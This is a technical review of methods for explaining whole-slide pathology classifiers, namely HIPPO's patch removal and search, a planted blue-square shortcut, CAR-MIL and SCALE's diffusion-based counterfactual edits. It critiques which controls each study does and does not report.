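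Tissue close to the tumour partly explains the remaining positive calls. When the researchers also removed a margin of about a millimetre around each tumour outline, the number of positive calls fell from 13 to 6. They then took rings of tissue of that width from just outside the tumours and added them to normal slides. On average, rings from 10 of the 49 positive slides were enough to make the UNI head call a normal slide positive, compared with 5 for the Phikon head.

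A metastasis can change the tissue around it, so the head may have learned a real sign of disease. Pathologists may also have missed some tumour cells outside their outlines. Or the rings may have carried over stain or scanner effects from their original slides. Adding tissue from the same slides but far from any tumour would help distinguish these explanations, but Kaczmarzyk and colleagues don't report doing so.

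UNI's poor result in the last column of the table depends on a single patch from a single slide. RetCCL, the weakest encoder overall, detected that patch every time. When Kaczmarzyk and colleagues instead added random samples of 1 to 64 tumour patches, UNI was the most sensitive encoder and RetCCL the least. For most encoders, sensitivity levelled off at about 16 patches, or a quarter of a square millimetre of tumour.

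They also searched for the largest amount of tumour that a head could miss, by repeatedly adding whichever tumour patch kept the score lowest. In some cases they could add up to 1.5 mm², about 90 patches, before the head classified the slide as positive. This is a worst case, since the search selects the patches that raise the score least. But real patients have such patches, and a small metastasis might consist mostly of them.

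HIPPO can also help explain individual errors. The CTransPath head missed one metastasis, and its attention was concentrated on fat. Removing the fat corrected the prediction, so the fat contributed to the error. But adding the same fat to the 42 other positive slides that this head had classified correctly caused only one new error, so the fat seems to matter only when the evidence for a tumour is already weak.

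### A blue square in the normal slides

Kaczmarzyk and colleagues deliberately added a shortcut to the data, as the PICASSO team did with folds. They added 36 copies of the embedding of a blue square to every normal slide, to imitate a pathologist's pen marks. A UNI head trained on these data had a balanced accuracy of 1.0 on test slides with the same marks.

The head's attention map highlighted the tumours, so a pathologist who checked the map would have found nothing wrong. But the head still classified all 49 positive slides as positive after the tumours were removed, so the map was misleading about what the head needed to make those predictions.

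The result shows that the head doesn't need the tumour, but not what it uses instead. The positive slides never contained a blue square, so removing patches from them can't show that the head uses the square. Adding the square to a slide with a tumour, and checking whether the prediction changes to negative, would test this directly. The published experiments don't include this test, though in this case the researchers already knew what the head was using.

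They looked instead for individual patches with a large effect. In one slide, the most influential patch changed the ordinary head's output by 0.733 but the shortcut head's by only 0.004. In another, the changes were 0.008 for the ordinary head and 0.007 for the shortcut head. The absence of influential patches is therefore an unreliable sign of a shortcut, because an ordinary head can also lack them, for example when many tumour patches support the same prediction.

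### Search against attention

For survival and gene mutations, nobody can outline the responsible tissue in advance, so HIPPO searches for it. It temporarily removes each patch in turn, measures the change in the output, permanently deletes the patch with the largest effect in the chosen direction, and repeats this on the remaining patches.

Kaczmarzyk and colleagues applied HIPPO to survival heads trained on UNI embeddings of TCGA breast cancers and melanomas. They removed the 1% of patches with the most attention from high-risk slides and recomputed the risk. The risk went up in 45% of the melanomas and 40% of the breast cancers, so the removed patches had been lowering it. The patches found by HIPPO's search always changed the risk in the expected direction.

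The first result shows how often a heatmap can mislead on real slides. The second is nearly guaranteed, because the search selects patches by the same effect that the comparison measures.

The same caution applies to the third task, predicting mutations in the gene *IDH*, a marker of prognosis in brain tumours called gliomas. Here the heads used CONCH embeddings and had an average balanced accuracy of 0.89. For 38 slides in which a head had missed the mutation, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues removed 20% of the patches, chosen either by attention or by the search:

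| Head | Corrected after removal by attention | Corrected after removal by search |
|---|---|---|
| Attention pooling | 16% | 76% |
| Vision transformer | 18% or 27%, depending on how they computed attention | 82% |

For the attention-pooling head, the patches selected by search and by attention overlapped by 70% in the median slide. A few patches can evidently determine the prediction. In one slide where the overlap was 89%, selecting patches by search raised the mutation probability from 0.24 to 0.93, while selecting them by attention raised it only to 0.30.

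But an effective search might make almost any slide look mutated. If it also turned three quarters of the correctly classified unmutated slides positive, the patches it finds would not specifically explain the errors. The paper does not run the search on those slides or compare the patches it finds with random ones.

In HIPPO's best-known biological result, adding lymphocyte-rich patches from low-risk slides to high-risk ones lowered the average predicted risk from 0.37 to 0.20 in breast cancer and from 0.60 to 0.25 in melanoma. A patch counted as lymphocyte-rich if a cell-detection network found more than 20 cells in it, including more than 10 immune cells and more than 5 tumour cells.

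This agrees with what pathologists know about lymphocytes and survival, but the drop in risk may be partly due to the choice of donor slides. A low-risk slide scores low because the attention-weighted average of its patches' scores is low, so adding almost any large sample of those patches would tend to lower a high-risk slide's score. Adding an equal number of lymphocyte-poor patches from the same donors would show how much of the drop is due to the lymphocytes.

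The removal experiment avoids this problem because it uses no donor. Removing the lymphocyte-rich patches from low-risk slides raised the predicted risk by 179% in breast cancer and 98% in melanoma. The risks rose from 0.002 to 0.005 and from 0.064 to 0.126, respectively, but stayed far below the level of a high-risk slide. The melanoma head was also barely better than chance, with a concordance index of 0.557. The lymphocyte-rich patches affect these heads' predictions, but most of the low risk comes from something else.

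HIPPO also has its own simulated lymphocyte therapy, in which copying a melanoma's lymphocyte-rich patches 100 times lowered the risk by 20.8%. The effect grew steadily with the number of copies. This was almost inevitable, because more copies only increase A, which moves the score closer to S_T.

### Work since HIPPO

Two of HIPPO's developers later co-wrote the preprint on PICASSO, which edits features within patches. Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Attention Heatmaps* that hardly anyone has checked whether heatmaps for slide classifiers are valid, and they propose a general framework for evaluating them.

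*CAR-MIL* (Chraki, Marza and colleagues, 2026) builds the counterfactual into training. Its head has two attention branches that share one classifier. The first learns to make the correct prediction. The second learns attention scores that stay close to the first branch's but weaken the evidence for the correct class. The second branch's heatmap is meant to show tissue that counts as evidence against the diagnosis.

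They tested this on sets of handwritten digits, where the rule behind each label shows which digits count for or against it. In one task, the score for finding both kinds of evidence rose from 53.1 with ordinary attention pooling to 89.7. The score for supporting evidence alone was 86.8 for both methods, so the whole gain came from the second map. That map still describes a different weighting of the same patches, so it can't show how the head would respond to different tissue.

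### SCALE's prototypes

*SCALE* comes from several of the researchers behind CLEAR-HPV and does change the tissue. Its sparse autoencoder learned 12,288 features from the UNI2-h embeddings of 141 million TCGA patches. To produce a counterfactual, SCALE does the following:

1. For each feature, it takes the ten patches with the highest activation and averages their complete lists of activations. This average is the concept's prototype.
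2. For a change such as "normal to tumour", it picks the feature whose attention-weighted activation is most elevated in the target class.
3. It ranks the slide's patches by attention and selects those at the top.
4. It moves each selected patch's activations z towards the prototype p and decodes the result.
5. A diffusion model draws new tissue from the edited embeddings.
6. UNI2-h encodes the new tissue, and the original head makes a new prediction.

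The last step matters most for a causal claim because SCALE, unlike PICASSO, runs the whole predictor on an image. A change in the output therefore can't come from an embedding that UNI2-h would never produce.

SCALE fixes the strength of the edit and increases the number of edited patches, which produces a curve of probability against the share of the slide that has changed. Many other counterfactual methods instead search for the smallest change that alters the prediction.

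The edit itself is

z′ = z + s(p − z)

x′ = (1 − β)x + β·decode(z′)

with s = 0.9 and β = 0.1. If we multiply this out, the embedding that reaches the diffusion model is 90% the original, 1% the original's reconstruction and only 9% the decoded prototype. That is a surprisingly small shift for turning normal colon into cancer. Either the diffusion model amplifies it greatly or the published formula has the two weights the wrong way round.

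### How SCALE keeps the tissue plausible

The first safeguard is the prototype, which includes everything that tends to accompany the feature, so the target resembles real tissue. When SCALE raised a single feature instead, the images often contained artefacts or unintended changes. PICASSO obtained sensible images by changing single features, but it used a different encoder, autoencoder and image generator.

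The second safeguard is the diffusion model, which was trained to generate tissue images from real embeddings. The third is the way SCALE joins patches. It works through overlapping windows of 4 × 4 patches, starting each window from the tissue already generated. It fully replaces only the central 2 × 2 patches and blends 10% new image with 90% existing image around them. The visible seams were much weaker than when SCALE generated each window separately (3.70 against 18.92 on a measure of excess contrast at the borders).

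Six pathologists reviewed 30 cases, with two reviewing each case, without knowing which method produced each image. In 55 of 60 assessments, they rated SCALE's image as more plausible than those from single-feature editing and from separate windows. In 58 of 60, they judged the edited image closer to the target diagnosis than the original was.

These results are good, but the comparisons were easy. Both alternatives had obvious flaws, and the original image in the second test belonged to the other class. The reviewers did not have to distinguish SCALE's images from real tissue with the target diagnosis, which would be a harder test of realism.

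### Results by task

The main evaluation covered 134 slides from 101 TCGA cases:

| Change | Probability of the target class |
|---|---|
| Prostate cancer, growth pattern 4 to 5 | above 0.9 with about 1% of patches edited |
| Normal colon to cancer | near 1.0 with about 6% |
| Normal kidney to cancer | near 1.0 with about 25% |
| Normal breast or lung to cancer | about 0.9 with 25% |
| HPV-positive to HPV-negative | near 1.0 with 50% |
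| HPV-negative to HPV-positive | above 0.5 only after 50%, about 0.7 with 100% |

Two further changes, from prostate patterns 1–3 to pattern 4 and to pattern 5, produced gradual increases. The two HPV directions differed most. The head confidently predicts HPV-negative when tissue resembles the HPV-negative prototype, but its prediction remains uncertain even when a slide is redrawn completely towards the HPV-positive one. The head may rely on several signs of HPV, with the chosen prototype capturing only some of them.

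Choosing patches by attention always worked at least as well as choosing the same number at random. This shows that the location of an edit matters, but it doesn't test whether the concept matters, because both versions steered towards the same prototype. *SCALE* reports no edits of equal strength towards an unrelated prototype, such as muscle. It also doesn't clearly report what happens when the diffusion model redraws the selected patches without steering. A head might treat some trace of the generator as a sign of cancer. Redrawing without steering would be the most valuable check for the prostate head's jump after 1% of patches were edited.

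The HPV results provide a partial substitute. If redrawing always pushed the head in the same direction, it couldn't raise the probability of both "negative" and "positive", so at least one of the two shifts must come from the steering. A constant push towards "negative" could still explain why that direction was so much easier. The four changes from normal tissue to cancer have no reverse direction to compare.

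### Realism against specificity

In the earlier example, one head computes 2a from tumour density a, the other computes 2b from dark staining b, and the two properties have a correlation of 0.9. If HIPPO replaces patches at (a, b) = (1, 1) with patches at (−1, −1), both heads' outputs fall from 2 to −2. The edit is realistic, but we can't use it to distinguish a head that uses tumour density from one that uses staining.

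Setting b to 0 distinguishes the heads but produces an unusual patch. SCALE would build its staining prototype from the ten darkest patches. If their average staining were 3, their average tumour density would be about 2.7, so steering towards the prototype would raise both heads' scores. Averaging complete activations makes the edit more realistic, but it also changes other properties, including any stain colour or organ that the ten patches share.

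| | HIPPO | Editing one feature | SCALE |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | the set of patches | one direction in the embedding | the patch's tissue, towards a prototype |
| What may be unreal | the mixture of patches | the embedding | the generated image |
| What a change in output shows | the prediction depends on those patches | the head responds to that direction | the predictor responds to that kind of generated tissue |
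| Main comparison | equally many high-attention patches | random features, in PICASSO's tumour test | equally many patches in random places |

HIPPO's removal tests come closest to showing that the model uses a concept, because they measure how the head's output changes when tissue normally in its input is removed. However, the tests remove whole regions, and a lymphocyte-rich patch also contains tumour cells, supporting tissue and stain, so the effect may not come from the lymphocytes alone. SCALE's results show what is enough to change a prediction. If a basaloid prototype raises the HPV score, that doesn't prove that basaloid cells produced the score on any unedited slide.

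A more selective version of HIPPO could narrow the gap. Researchers could replace each darkly stained patch with a paler one of the same tumour density, using SAE features or cell counts to match the other properties. Every patch would still be real. But when density and staining are closely correlated, a single slide might contain few suitable replacements. Using patches from other slides would provide more, but would also introduce differences in scanning and staining.
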